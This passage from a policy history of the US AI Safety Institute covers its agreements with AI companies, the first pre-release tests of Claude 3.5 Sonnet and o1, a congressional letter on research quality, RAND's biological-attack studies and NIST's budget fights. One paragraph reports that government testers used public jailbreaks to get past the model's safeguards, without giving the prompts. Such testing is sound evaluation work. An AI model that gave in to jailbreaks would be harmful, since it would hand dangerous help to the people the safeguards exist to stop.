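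Part of the answer is that AI was unusual among new technologies. A few companies controlled the most advanced models, the models' abilities were changing within months, and the possible harms included mass casualties. But Kelly could demonstrate only the first two, and the mass casualties remained a forecast.

The other part of the answer is that the institute's guidance was voluntary and its budget was small. Kelly stressed that the institute was not a regulator, so a company that disagreed with its guidance could ignore it. Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher who worked there from April 2024 to January 2025, said in a talk, *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025), that it ran on "basically couch change" from the Commerce Department's budget. His work cost the government nothing, because Stanford lent him to the institute and paid his salary. If the feared harms never came,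 the country would have spent a few million dollars and would still have some useful benchmarks.

The institute's low cost was a good reason to let it exist but did little to justify expanding it, because the argument weakened as officials requested more money. Kelly nonetheless told Allen that the country should be "doubling down" on resources for AI safety to keep up with AI development.

A voluntary office can also have unintended effects. Reich worried that people would treat the institute as a certification agency, although its tests covered only a few specific risks. He said companies had an interest in government testing because it let them show that they were not just evaluating themselves, and because it might help them if they faced legal claims after a disaster.

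### Access to the companies' models

The institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on August 29, 2024. The agreements provided for access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work with the UK AI Safety Institute to suggest safety improvements to both companies. The agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Reich said that, as far as he knew, no company had withdrawn from the voluntary arrangements by the time he left.

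Two months later, the US Department of Commerce reviewed the order's first year in *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). It listed staff hired, guidance published, agreements signed and one model tested before release, and said the consortium had grown to about 280 members. These are achievements of an office getting started, and the review contains no finding about what any model could do. The department also said that developers had reported their red-teaming results to it under the order's reporting rules, so it had private evidence about risky abilities that it did not use in its public case.

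### The national security memorandum

President Biden gave the institute a clearer job on October 24, 2024, in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He made the institute the government's main point of contact with AI companies for voluntary testing before and after release. The institute would lead unclassified tests of risks in cybersecurity, biology, chemical weapons and *system autonomy*, meaning a model's ability to act on its own. The Energy Department would handle nuclear risks. Other agencies had to send the institute the results of their own AI safety tests within 30 days.

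Biden gave the institute 180 days, until April 22, 2025, to seek tests of at least two advanced models before their release, issue guidance for developers, and develop or recommend benchmarks for general abilities. Within 270 days, and at least once a year after that, it had to report its findings to the president and say whether its testing methods were adequate. The executive order had not given the institute a recurring task. Biden did not require the institute to report to Congress, which decided its funding.

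Biden's case in the memorandum still relied on forecasts. He wrote that current and near-future systems "could pose" significant risks. He expected AI to become more powerful because of better algorithms, more efficient hardware, rising investment and larger training datasets, trends he said showed little sign of slowing. He also argued that developing ways to test AI would help preserve American leadership. Testing was to cover, "as appropriate," the discrimination and threats to individuals that Harris had emphasized in London.

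### The first two tests

The institute and UK AISI tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024, and OpenAI's o1 before its release in December. They published the results about four weeks after the Claude release and two weeks after the o1 release, although each company saw the findings beforehand. In both cases they compared the new model with several already available to the public.

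In the American hacking test, each model had to find hidden strings of text, called flags, by breaking into deliberately flawed software or solving similar puzzles. The 40 challenges came from public competitions. In the o1 evaluation, testers gave each model ten attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. In another American test, models had to improve the quality or speed of machine-learning systems, and testers scored them on a scale from no improvement to the most that humans had achieved. The British tests used a mix of public and private tasks.

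| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level hacking (UK) | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning systems (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

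Some of these differences are too small to mean much. On the American hacking test, Claude solved 13 challenges and the best comparison model solved 14. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) calculated the margin of error from the spread of scores across tasks, and their formula gives about 7 percentage points for Claude's result, nearly three times the gap between the two models. The published figures for o1 on apprentice-level hacking also differ. The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gives 46 percent, level with the best comparison model, but NIST's web summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* (2024), gives 36 percent.

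The clearest gain was on the American hacking test, where o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model had solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them had. Otherwise, the testers judged it largely on par with the other models. They had tested an early version with faults in how it used software tools, so the released model may have been more capable.

In biology, the American testers used multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research, such as interpreting DNA sequences. Claude did significantly worse than human experts on most sets of questions, but with bioinformatics software it outscored them on DNA and protein sequences. The testers would have missed this if they had only tested the model without the software, which supports the institute's claim that good testing takes skill. The questions did not measure whether the model could help a novice make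 a weapon.

The most worrying result concerned Claude's *safeguards*, the training and filters meant to stop a model from answering dangerous requests. US testers tried publicly available *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around these protections, and most of them worked. UK testers could also routinely get past the safeguards. The finding was solid and relevant to current products, but it was not new, since earlier research had found the same weakness in other systems, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024).

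### From forecast to measurement

The tests let officials report how each of the two models performed on a fixed set of tasks, whereas in November 2023 they could only say that advanced models might help attackers.

US AISI and UK AISI warned in both technical reports that their results did not show whether a model was safe or fit for release, and that estimating the size and probability of the risks would require other information. The results may understate the models' abilities, because the testers had little time and spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost.

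The findings did not suggest an emergency either, since both models mostly performed like systems already in use. A supporter of the institute could reasonably say that this was useful to know and that the government would need experienced testers when a more dangerous model arrived. A skeptic could reply that the tests had found little to justify a larger office. Both tests examined hacking and biology, the subjects of Harris's forecasts in London, but neither measured the harms that she said people were already suffering.

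The results also came too late for the fiscal 2025 budget request, which the administration sent to Congress in the spring of 2024, before the institute had tested any models. The o1 results appeared on December 18, about a month before Trump revoked the order.

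## The House Science Committee's letter on evidence and awards

On December 14, 2023, nearly a year before the institute published its first test results, six members of Congress wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, about the institute's plans to pay outside organizations for work on AI safety. They questioned the quality of the research the institute was likely to draw on. Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, and Zoe Lofgren of California, its senior Democrat, led the letter. The other signers were the Republican and Democratic leaders of two subcommittees: Mike Collins and Haley Stevens of the research subcommittee, and Jay Obernolte and Valerie Foushee of the investigations subcommittee.

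The signers' committee writes the laws that authorize NIST's work, and in the letter they recalled their support for the 2020 and 2022 acts that gave the agency its AI duties. They applauded its efforts on trustworthy AI and asked for a briefing on how it would choose recipients and spend the money, but did not ask it to close the institute. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), a press release from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office, summarized the letter as a call for transparent awards and sound methods. The release mistakenly credited Biden's executive order with establishing the institute.

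### Awards without a public notice

The members had learned that NIST planned to fund outside research through the institute. NIST had not published a funding notice or announced a competition, and it had not mentioned the awards at a public listening session in November or a briefing for congressional staff in December.

A funding notice announces available money to every qualified group and commits the agency to criteria for judging applications. Without one, officials choose among the organizations they already know. In a field as small as AI safety was in 2023, these organizations were likely to include groups that had advised the government on the policy.

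Federal law encourages competition for grants but does not always require it, so NIST may have had a lawful way to make the awards. The institute was only six weeks old, with no director and no appropriation of its own, and its plans may not have been firm enough to announce. That would explain why NIST published no notice better than it explains why NIST did not mention the plan at the staff briefing, where it could have described it as tentative.

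### The members' view of the research

The members' second complaint was that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential" and had not been improved by answering criticism from subject matter experts. They added that researchers in the field disagreed about its scope, categories and definitions, and that standards "cannot be based on speculation."

The lawmakers also described research they did not want NIST to fund, including work that does little to reduce risks, evaluations that lack validity and research conducted behind corporate secrecy, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding*. A test is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. For example, a multiple-choice exam about laboratory methods may be a poor measure of whether a chatbot can help someone carry them out.

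Even the administration's own statements supported the complaint about definitions. In London six weeks earlier, Harris had wanted "AI safety" to cover faulty insurance algorithms and faked photographs, while Raimondo had discussed only the most advanced models.

The claim that findings were "often" self-referential is harder to assess. A group of researchers can mislead itself if each report cites the previous one's forecast as though it were a result. But showing that this happens often would require surveying the field's citations, and the members relied on a few examples in their footnotes. Researchers across AI also routinely post papers online before peer review, months before a conference accepts them.

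### "Sparks" and the "mirage"

One footnoted example was *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research posted in March 2023. They tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on mathematics, programming, law, medicine and many other subjects, and had it draw a unicorn in computer code. They concluded that it could reasonably be viewed as an early, incomplete form of artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with roughly the breadth of human ability.

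The members had good grounds to call this weak science. Bubeck and colleagues admitted that their approach was subjective and informal. Outsiders could not repeat the tests on the same early version of the model, and OpenAI had not disclosed its training data, so they could not check whether that data included similar problems.

The members contrasted this paper with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford, which won an award at a leading AI conference the same week as the letter. It addresses a narrower question. Earlier researchers had reported that language models seemed to gain some abilities suddenly as they grew, scoring near zero on a task until they reached a certain size and then improving sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that these jumps came mostly from how researchers scored the tests.

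Suppose a task has *L* parts and a model earns credit only if it gets every part right. If it gets each part right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, its chance of credit is *p*ᴸ. The table shows this chance for a task with ten parts.

| Accuracy on each part | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model's accuracy on each part of a task can rise steadily while its score on the whole task stays near zero and then jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic problems given to OpenAI's GPT-3 family of models. When they gave partial credit, the sudden jumps largely became smooth gains. They also found that more than 92 percent of the sudden abilities reported in a large public collection of language tests appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gave partial credit.

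The "mirage" paper does not refute *Sparks*. *Sparks* described what GPT-4 could do, and its conclusion did not depend on whether those abilities had arrived suddenly or gradually, so a critic could accept both papers or reject both. *Sparks* is also an odd example of AI safety research, since its main claim was about how capable a company's model was.

The "mirage" paper was more useful to the institute than the members suggested. If abilities grow smoothly under a suitable measure, testers have a better chance of anticipating a dangerous one, and developing suitable measures was NIST's job. But the harsher scoring may be the right one for judging danger. Someone attempting a ten-step laboratory procedure needs all ten steps to work, so steady progress on each step could still produce an abrupt change in what that person can achieve.

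### A sentence about extinction

The members also cited a May 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed the 22-word statement, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

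The members were right that the sentence offers no evidence. It was a statement of what a group of well-informed people feared, not a research finding, and it has some value as expert judgment about harm that nobody has seen. It does not include an estimate of how likely that harm is or an explanation of how it would happen, and anyone writing a technical standard would need both. Some of the signers ran the companies whose products they were warning about, and critics have disagreed over whether that makes the warning more or less credible.

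The example is a weak criticism of NIST. Biden had not cited the statement in the executive order. The members' warning would have applied if NIST had based a standard on the statement.

### RAND's studies of biological attacks

The third example, from RAND, came closest to the institute's work. RAND is a large nonprofit research organization that does much of its work for the federal government. In October 2023, Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest of RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, an early report on whether chatbots could help people plan such an attack.

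For a RAND report, Mouton and colleagues had researchers play attackers and question chatbots, which the report did not name. The chatbots did not give explicit instructions for making a weapon, but they did offer help with planning, such as weighing ways to spread an agent and suggesting a cover story for obtaining it. The report had no comparison group, so readers could not tell whether a person with an ordinary search engine would have done just as well. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged this, calling it an open question whether the models added to the threat from information already online.

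The members' criticism was therefore a fair description of the October report, but RAND had presented that report as preliminary and was already running the comparison. RAND published the results on January 25, 2024, six weeks after the letter. It had assigned 12 teams of three people to four attack scenarios. In each scenario, one team could use only the internet, and the other two could each also use a different chatbot. Each person could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Specialists then scored the teams' written plans on whether the biology and the operation would work.

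In RAND's study, teams with a chatbot did not produce significantly better plans for a biological attack than teams without one. RAND concluded that the models could not usefully help plan such an attack at the time, and that their troubling answers mostly repeated information available online. With only four teams in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit, and RAND said it would want more models and more researchers in a future study. RAND also did not measure how far the models were from being useful.

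Those results are now out of date. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards on new models because they could no longer rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons. In late 2026 NIST was still taking comments on how to measure such help.

The RAND studies are evidence both for and against the letter. The first report was alarming but had no control group, and a careless agency could have based guidance on it. The follow-up, however, shows that people in the field could test a frightening claim and publish a result that weakened it, which is the kind of research the members wanted NIST to fund.

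### RAND's part in the executive order

Politico reported in December 2023 that the institute was planning a research partnership with RAND. It also reported, in an article by Brendan Bordelon published just after the letter, that RAND had played a key role in Biden's executive order. If both reports are right, RAND helped write NIST's assignments and then stood to receive money for work on them.

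The fullest official account of the connection is hostile to RAND. In September 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, demanding documents. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published the letter, which relied heavily on Politico. Cruz wrote that a senior information scientist and others at RAND had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4 of Biden's executive order, which contains the reporting rules and NIST's safety tasks. According to Cruz, Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed the order, but a RAND spokesperson later described it as initial recommendations for some provisions.

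Cruz added that the order contained all six policy recommendations that a RAND official had made to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. The overlap is consistent with RAND having influenced the order but does not prove it, since other people were recommending similar measures that summer. The House committee also already knew RAND. The House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the record of its June 2023 hearing, lists Matheny first among the witnesses whose written answers it includes. Matheny had also worked on technology policy in Biden's White House before moving to RAND.

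Cruz said Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on the potential risks of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy was a funder close to *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many people in the movement regard an AI catastrophe as a leading concern. Cruz wrongly called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI. Its main donors were Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reported that Moskovitz did have a stake in Anthropic, and that he moved it to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

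Cruz also pointed out that Matheny was on the board of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy funded and which placed AI specialists in federal agencies and think tanks. He described Matheny as one of the five members of the trust that oversees Anthropic. According to Anthropic, this was out of date because Matheny had left the trust in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work.

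Much of Cruz's letter is about alleged government censorship of social media, and he gave no evidence that the institute had any part in that. The documented funding and board seats matter more narrowly, because when one donor supports many of the people in a small field, the likely authors, reviewers and advisers may all depend on the same money, and disagreement can become risky. That could produce the self-referential research the House members complained about. Shared funding does not make a particular finding wrong, however. RAND took Open Philanthropy's money and still published a study that undercut fears about chatbots and biological attacks.

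The same suspicion affected the institute's hiring. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported, citing unnamed sources, that some NIST employees were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, a researcher with ties to effective altruism, reportedly because they feared for the agency's objectivity. Christiano had helped develop the method of training chatbots on human ratings of their answers, and few candidates could match his technical credentials. Raimondo made him the institute's head of AI safety in April, just after he left the Anthropic trust on which Matheny had served.

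Most people who understood how to test advanced models worked for the companies that built them or for nonprofits with a few large donors, so excluding everyone with such ties would have left the institute short of expertise. If NIST had held open competitions and published its reasons for each choice, other scientists could have judged whether it had chosen well, though the ties would have remained.

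### Speed against quality

The members wrote that NIST's work "should not be rushed at the expense of doing it right." They argued that new sets of tests for successive generations of language models could take years to develop, even before anyone considered how different industries use the models.

Biden had given NIST 270 days, and 225 were left on the day of the letter. The conflict was small for benchmarks, since NIST only had to start work on them in that time. But NIST had to finish the guidelines, and it could not write good advice on testing much faster than researchers learned how to test.

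NIST handled the problem partly by publishing drafts. On July 26, 2024, the deadline, it released the final version of its generative AI supplement and, for comment, a draft of the institute's guidance on preventing misuse of advanced models. Releasing a draft lets an agency meet a deadline and still invite the expert criticism that the committee members found missing from the field.

Delay also carried a risk, since a test that takes three years to perfect may measure abilities that every new model already has. The members did not discuss this, and by the following spring Lucas was impatient. After a hearing in May 2024 he asked Locascio in writing why the institute had not published its vision document sooner. NIST (2024) replied that the document had come about three months after the director's appointment, and that the institute had needed the time to build a team and consult a range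 of people. Lucas could consistently want a clear plan early and careful science later, but an agency receiving both requests would still have found it hard to choose a pace.

### What NIST did about outside awards

NIST does not appear to have published a reply to the letter, and neither the agency nor the committee seems to have released an account of the briefing the members requested. Lucas's two written questions about the institute after the May hearing concerned the vision document and the $50 million the administration wanted for the following year, not outside awards.

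The planned RAND award seems never to have been made. The letter and the publicity may have stopped it, but budget cuts are a better-documented explanation. NIST's research budget fell by $33 million in fiscal 2024, and the agency told Foushee, who had asked about canceled grants, that $12.3 million of the cut would come from grants and similar awards. Most of that was money it had not yet awarded, which would have included any funds planned for RAND. NIST also dropped the final $3.8 million year of a forensic science center it had supported for nine years, citing only budget cuts. It did not explain what happened to the RAND plan, so any link between the plan and the cuts is an inference.

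Later awards are easier to follow:

| Date | Recipient | Work | How NIST chose | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Carnegie Mellon University | Research center on testing AI | Existing NIST grant program | $6 million |
| August 2025 | Five organizations, including Battelle and Deloitte | Tests of chemical and biological abilities | Open competition | Up to $3 million, shared |
| September 2025 | Analygence | Tests of hacking ability | Two bids under an existing contract | Up to $2.1 million |

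The Carnegie Mellon grant supported NIST's AI Innovation Lab, a separate part of the agency. Raimondo announced the grant and named the program that paid for it. NIST did not say in the announcement whether other universities had applied, so the grant only partly meets the letter's standard of openness.

The chemical and biological contracts meet that standard much better. The institute published its request for offers on April 2, 2025, and NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities of AI* specified "full and open competition." The institute answered bidders' questions publicly and amended the request four times. It also described the work as a new requirement with no existing contractor, so RAND was not already doing that job for the institute under contract.

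By the time NIST chose the winners in August, the institute had become CAISI. The award notice, NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities of AI* (2025), lists Battelle, Deloitte Consulting, Frontier Design Group, SecureBio and Signature Science. RAND is not listed, and the notice does not indicate whether it applied. The agreements let NIST place orders as needed under set terms, so the $3 million was a spending limit rather than a payment.

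Bidding for the hacking contract was less open. NIST limited it to small businesses already on its list of cybersecurity contractors and received two bids, according to HigherGov (2025), a database of government contracts. For tests of models' ability to write software and do AI research, NIST published a notice asking possible contractors to identify themselves before it wrote a contract. The letter may have encouraged these practices, but federal purchasing rules would have required some competition anyway, and NIST did not cite the letter in the notices.

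The letter may also have influenced the institute's research. The institute's 2024 reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, which gave margins of error and stated their limits, came much closer to what the members had demanded than the examples in the letter's footnotes did. However, outsiders could not rerun the British tests that used private tasks.

### The signers and the institute's money

On February 22, 2024, ten weeks after the letter, three of its six signers asked the House Appropriations Committee for an additional $10 million to establish the institute. Stevens and Obernolte led the request and Lofgren joined it, according to *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, 2024). They expected NIST to use the money to hire red-teaming experts, set up a joint research center on testing methods and support the institute's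 consortium. Some of the money might therefore have gone to outside researchers, the kind of spending they had questioned in December.

Those three members saw doubts about the research as a reason to fund better research. Obernolte later sponsored a bill to write the office into law, and he said in 2026 that it probably needed close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026).

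Lucas, Collins and Foushee did not join the February request. Lucas later asked NIST to justify the $50 million, but committee chairmen ordinarily ask such questions, and this one is not evidence that he thought the science too weak to fund. Collins and Foushee may not have objected to the funding either, since members decline to sign funding requests for many reasons. The six signers of the December letter had no direct control over the money, and they did not use the letter to urge the appropriations committees to give the institute less.

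## The first two budget rounds, fiscal years 2024 and 2025

On January 5, 2024, about seven weeks before Stevens and Obernolte made their request, four senators wrote to Jeanne Shaheen and Jerry Moran, who led the Senate appropriations subcommittee responsible for NIST. Republicans Todd Young and Mike Rounds and Democrats Martin Heinrich and Maria Cantwell asked for $10 million to establish the institute in fiscal 2024, which had begun three months earlier. The law firm Akin's *"Group of Four" Call on Appropriators to Fund AI Safety Institute* (2024) lists Majority Leader Chuck Schumer as a signer. Schumer belonged to an informal group on AI with Young, Rounds and Heinrich, but the fourth signature on the letter is Cantwell's.

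The senators' reasons were mostly about leadership (U.S. Senate, 2024). They called the institute a "cost-effective strategy" for keeping the country ahead in AI and showing that it would cooperate with the governments that had met at Bletchley Park. They also wanted it to support American industry and teach the public about AI. They described the dangers only as "potential challenges and risks" and named no incident, test result or particular threat.

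They were more specific about the spending and listed nearly the same uses that Stevens and Obernolte gave in February, which suggests that both groups got the list from NIST or the Commerce Department. Neither group explained why the amount should be $10 million.

### Ten million dollars from a smaller account

Two days after the senators wrote, congressional leaders agreed to limit non-defense spending for the year to $772.7 billion. The deal kept the government's total discretionary budget about level. In *Many Science Agencies Cut in Final FY24 Budget*, Ambrose (2024) reported for the American Institute of Physics that science programs often lost out to other priorities in a "mostly zero-sum budget."

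On March 9, 2024, Biden signed the spending law that covered NIST. The accompanying *Explanatory Statement Submitted by Mrs. Murray* (2024) allowed NIST up to $10 million for the institute. Patty Murray, who chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee, had entered the statement in the Congressional Record four days earlier, and section 4 of the law gave it the same standing as one negotiated by a conference of both chambers. MeriTalk's *Commerce, NIST Seeing Haircuts in FY2024 Spending Bill* described the same money as also covering NIST's duties under Biden's AI order.

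The senators got the $10 million figure they had sought, but the institute's supporters in Congress had wanted that money added to NIST's existing funds, and FedScoop reported that it was not. Congress gave NIST's research account $857.2 million for the agency's own research, excluding money that NIST only passes on to others, down from $890.5 million the year before. An additional $10 million would have raised that total to $867.2 million and funded the institute without taking money from other programs. Congress instead allowed NIST to use up to $10 million of the $857.2 million, so every dollar for the institute had to come out of another program.

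If NIST spent the full amount, the institute would use about 1.2 percent of the account and leave $847.2 million for everything else. Funding for NIST's other research would then fall by 4.9 percent from the previous year instead of 3.7 percent. A Democratic staff member on the House Science Committee told FedScoop that other areas of research could lose money as a result.

NIST also had limited freedom to choose which areas to cut. Szakal listed 16 activities that the agency would keep at their fiscal 2023 levels, in line with the law and its explanatory statement. They included quantum science, cybersecurity, forensic science, graphene, robotics training and pyrrhotite, a mineral that can make concrete foundations crumble. The cut and the institute's money both had to come from NIST's other activities.

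The phrase "up to $10 million" set no minimum, but Young, Rounds, Heinrich and Cantwell welcomed "$10 million in initial funding" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. Schumer kept the qualifier, announcing up to $10 million in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*. He said he had fought for the money and called it a "down payment."

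### Four ways to measure one cut

Reports that spring gave different figures for how much Congress had cut NIST's budget. The Computing Research Association's *FY24 Budget Update* (2024) reported a 10.4 percent cut for the whole agency and a 13.3 percent increase for its research account. The American Physical Society reported an 8 percent cut. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, quoted in Axios' *Congress misses the mark on science and tech funding* (2024), asked how NIST could carry out Biden's order after a cut of "nearly 12%."

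Most of the disagreement comes from *earmarks*, money that members of Congress direct to particular local projects. The earmarks in NIST's accounts went to projects outside the agency, which Senate aides told Axios included academic research centers and new equipment for universities. The table uses the account figures in NIST's FY 2025 budget summary.

| Millions of dollars | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 | Change |
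|---|---|---|---|
| All of NIST | 1,627.3 | 1,460.0 | −10.3% |
| All of NIST, without local projects | 1,232.5 | 1,157.0 | −6.1% |
| Research account | 953.0 | 1,080.0 | +13.3% |
| Research account, without local projects | 890.5 | 857.2 | −3.7% |

The research account appeared to grow because the local projects in it rose from $62.5 million to $222.8 million. The cuts that APS and Kaushik cited are larger, probably because they are measured from a fiscal 2023 figure that includes one-time supplemental money, which NIST leaves out. The last row matters most for the institute because NIST had to find the $10 million in that part of the budget.

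According to APS, Congress raised NIST's base budget by 18 percent in fiscal 2023, and the fiscal 2024 law reversed about half of that increase.

### Leaks, mold and a hiring freeze

On March 6, three days before Biden signed the law, The Washington Post reported on the state of NIST's campuses in Maryland and Colorado. More than a dozen people, including current and former employees and administration officials, described black mold, floods, blackouts, unreliable internet and too few staff, according to The Daily BS's *Biden Tech Agency Grapples With Lab Flooding and Funding Woes* (2024), which republished a news service's account. James Fekete, a former division chief, said his staff would "tarp up the microscope" when they expected rain. Kent Rochford, a former acting director, remembered a bucket under a roof leak and portable air conditioners everywhere.

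Fekete was a division chief only until 2018, and Rochford left NIST that year, so their stories were probably more than five years old. But more recent evidence supported them. In February 2024, *Decaying Facilities Threaten NIST's Physics Labs, Panel Finds* (Taylor, 2024) reported that outside experts thought the physics laboratories in Boulder, Colorado, needed hundreds of millions of dollars in repairs. NIST cited a National Academies estimate that about 63 percent of its research facilities did not meet federal standards for acceptable buildings. According to the National Academies' *Deficient Facilities Adversely Affect National Institute of Standards and Technology's Mission*, time spent on repairs and workarounds reduced technical staff's productivity by 10 to 40 percent. In one electron microscopy laboratory, researchers spent 30 percent of their time cleaning and protecting samples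 from dust.

Leaking roofs disrupt work with electron microscopes more than they disrupt AI testing, but AI testers also need power, a good network connection and colleagues, and NIST was short of all three. Axios reported that Locascio told a hearing on May 22 that the fiscal 2024 cuts had forced NIST to freeze hiring and let go of students and postdoctoral researchers. They had been working on standards for electric vehicles, clinical measurements and biology.

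Amazon was contributing $5 million in computing resources, equal to half the institute's maximum budget, and Microsoft was lending teams of engineers. The Post reported that some people in the field feared this would give large technology companies too much influence. The concern was reasonable because both companies had a commercial stake in how the government tested AI.

The Commerce Department's answer did not help the case for more money. Its spokesman, Charlie Andrews, said NIST would need additional resources "in the long term" but was carrying out its duties effectively. Locascio testified to the House Science Committee that the agency would meet every deadline in Biden's order, but that the work would be "very, very tough" without additional funding for the institute. Both statements could be true, since an agency can meet one year's deadlines by exhausting its staff. But an appropriator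 looking for savings could take the promise to meet the deadlines as evidence that NIST was coping.

### The request for $47.7 million more

The administration sent Congress its fiscal 2025 budget on March 11, 2024, two days after Biden signed the fiscal 2024 law. It asked for an increase of $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing at NIST, nearly five times the institute's maximum for fiscal 2024. The institute would have received only part of the increase, which included work on standards and risk management that other parts of the agency could do. NIST wrote in its summary that the increase would "invest in" the institute and "expand upon" Biden's order, but did not give the institute's share.

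The White House described the purpose more broadly in its own budget, which proposed $65 million for AI across the Commerce Department. *Highlights for Responsible AI from the Biden Administration's FY2025 Budget Proposal*, by Kraprayoon, Anderson-Samways and colleagues, reprinted the passage, in which the White House said the institute would evaluate "dangerous capabilities" and develop technical guidance for regulators considering new rules on issues such as algorithmic discrimination and watermarks for AI-generated content. Officials had insisted for months that the institute was not a regulator. That was still true, but a member of Congress who opposed new AI rules could now see it as helping the agencies that would write them.

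Kraprayoon and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington research group, supported the request by comparing the US institute with its British counterpart. Britain had started its institute with £100 million (about $126 million) and had already hired several leading researchers. The British figure was more than ten times the American one, but the ratio is only a rough guide because the British figure was a starting fund and the American one was a ceiling for a single year. Their point about recruiting is still fair, because both governments wanted to hire from the same small group of people.

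The request was also less affordable than it looked. NIST's total would rise by $38.5 million, or 2.6 percent, which is less than the AI increase alone. The administration kept the rise that small by leaving out all the local projects that Congress had added for fiscal 2024, which came to $222.8 million in the research account and $80.2 million in the construction account, or $303 million together. Excluding those projects, the budget for NIST's own work would grow by $341.5 million, or almost 30 percent. Appropriators could therefore grant the full request at roughly the stated cost only if members of Congress gave up projects in their own states and districts.

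The administration requested $47.7 million for AI, far less than the $178.3 million it wanted to modernize the radiation building. It also requested $45.4 million for repairs and $13.9 million for quantum science.

### More than 80 organizations

On April 23, 2024, more than 80 companies, universities and advocacy groups asked the appropriations committees to provide the full $47.7 million. The Federation of American Scientists (2024), which led the effort with four other groups, published the unusually broad list of signers. It included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the defense contractor Palantir, as well as the American Civil Liberties Union, the Free Software Foundation and the National Retail Federation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, known for predicting that advanced AI could destroy humanity, also signed. Anthropic, Google and Meta did not sign.

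In their letter, posted separately by the Federation of American Scientists (2024), the organizations argued mainly from NIST's reputation. They wrote that the agency had been a trusted and impartial source of technical standards for more than a century, and that good tests were "prerequisites" for any effective way of governing AI. In their view, measuring what AI systems could do would build public trust, which would support innovation. They said Congress had cut NIST's total budget by more than 10 percent just as it gave the agency new work, and cited the Post's article on the buildings. They also argued that the money would help preserve American technological leadership.

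The letter mentioned "potential risks" and safeguarding the public in general terms, but it described no harm that AI had caused and did not estimate any future harm. The breadth of the coalition may explain this. A civil liberties group worried about biased software and a research institute worried about extinction would have struggled to agree on a list of dangers, but they could agree that somebody should measure the technology. The letter was therefore good evidence of demand for NIST's work but weak evidence of its urgency. Appropriators would also have needed a breakdown of the $47.7 million to decide whether $20 million might be enough, and the letter did not give one.

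Varun Krovi, who worked on government relations for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, had made a similar argument in January in Government Executive's *Can NIST get it all done?* (2024). He acknowledged that NIST's funding had grown but said it was small next to the agency's responsibilities. The article also cited a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that NIST could plan better for its future staffing needs.

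Americans for Responsible Innovation, another leader of the April campaign, was still asking for the $47.7 million in January 2025. Robusto, in *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity*, argued for the group that NIST did basic work that no single company had an incentive to do. He compared NIST to the federal agencies that built and opened up the early internet. This is a stronger argument for public money than appeals to leadership or trust, because it explains why companies would not pay for the tests themselves. The comparison with the internet is limited, however, because the Defense Department paid for a working network, while NIST proposed to pay for ways of measuring products that companies were already building.

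### The House and Senate committees

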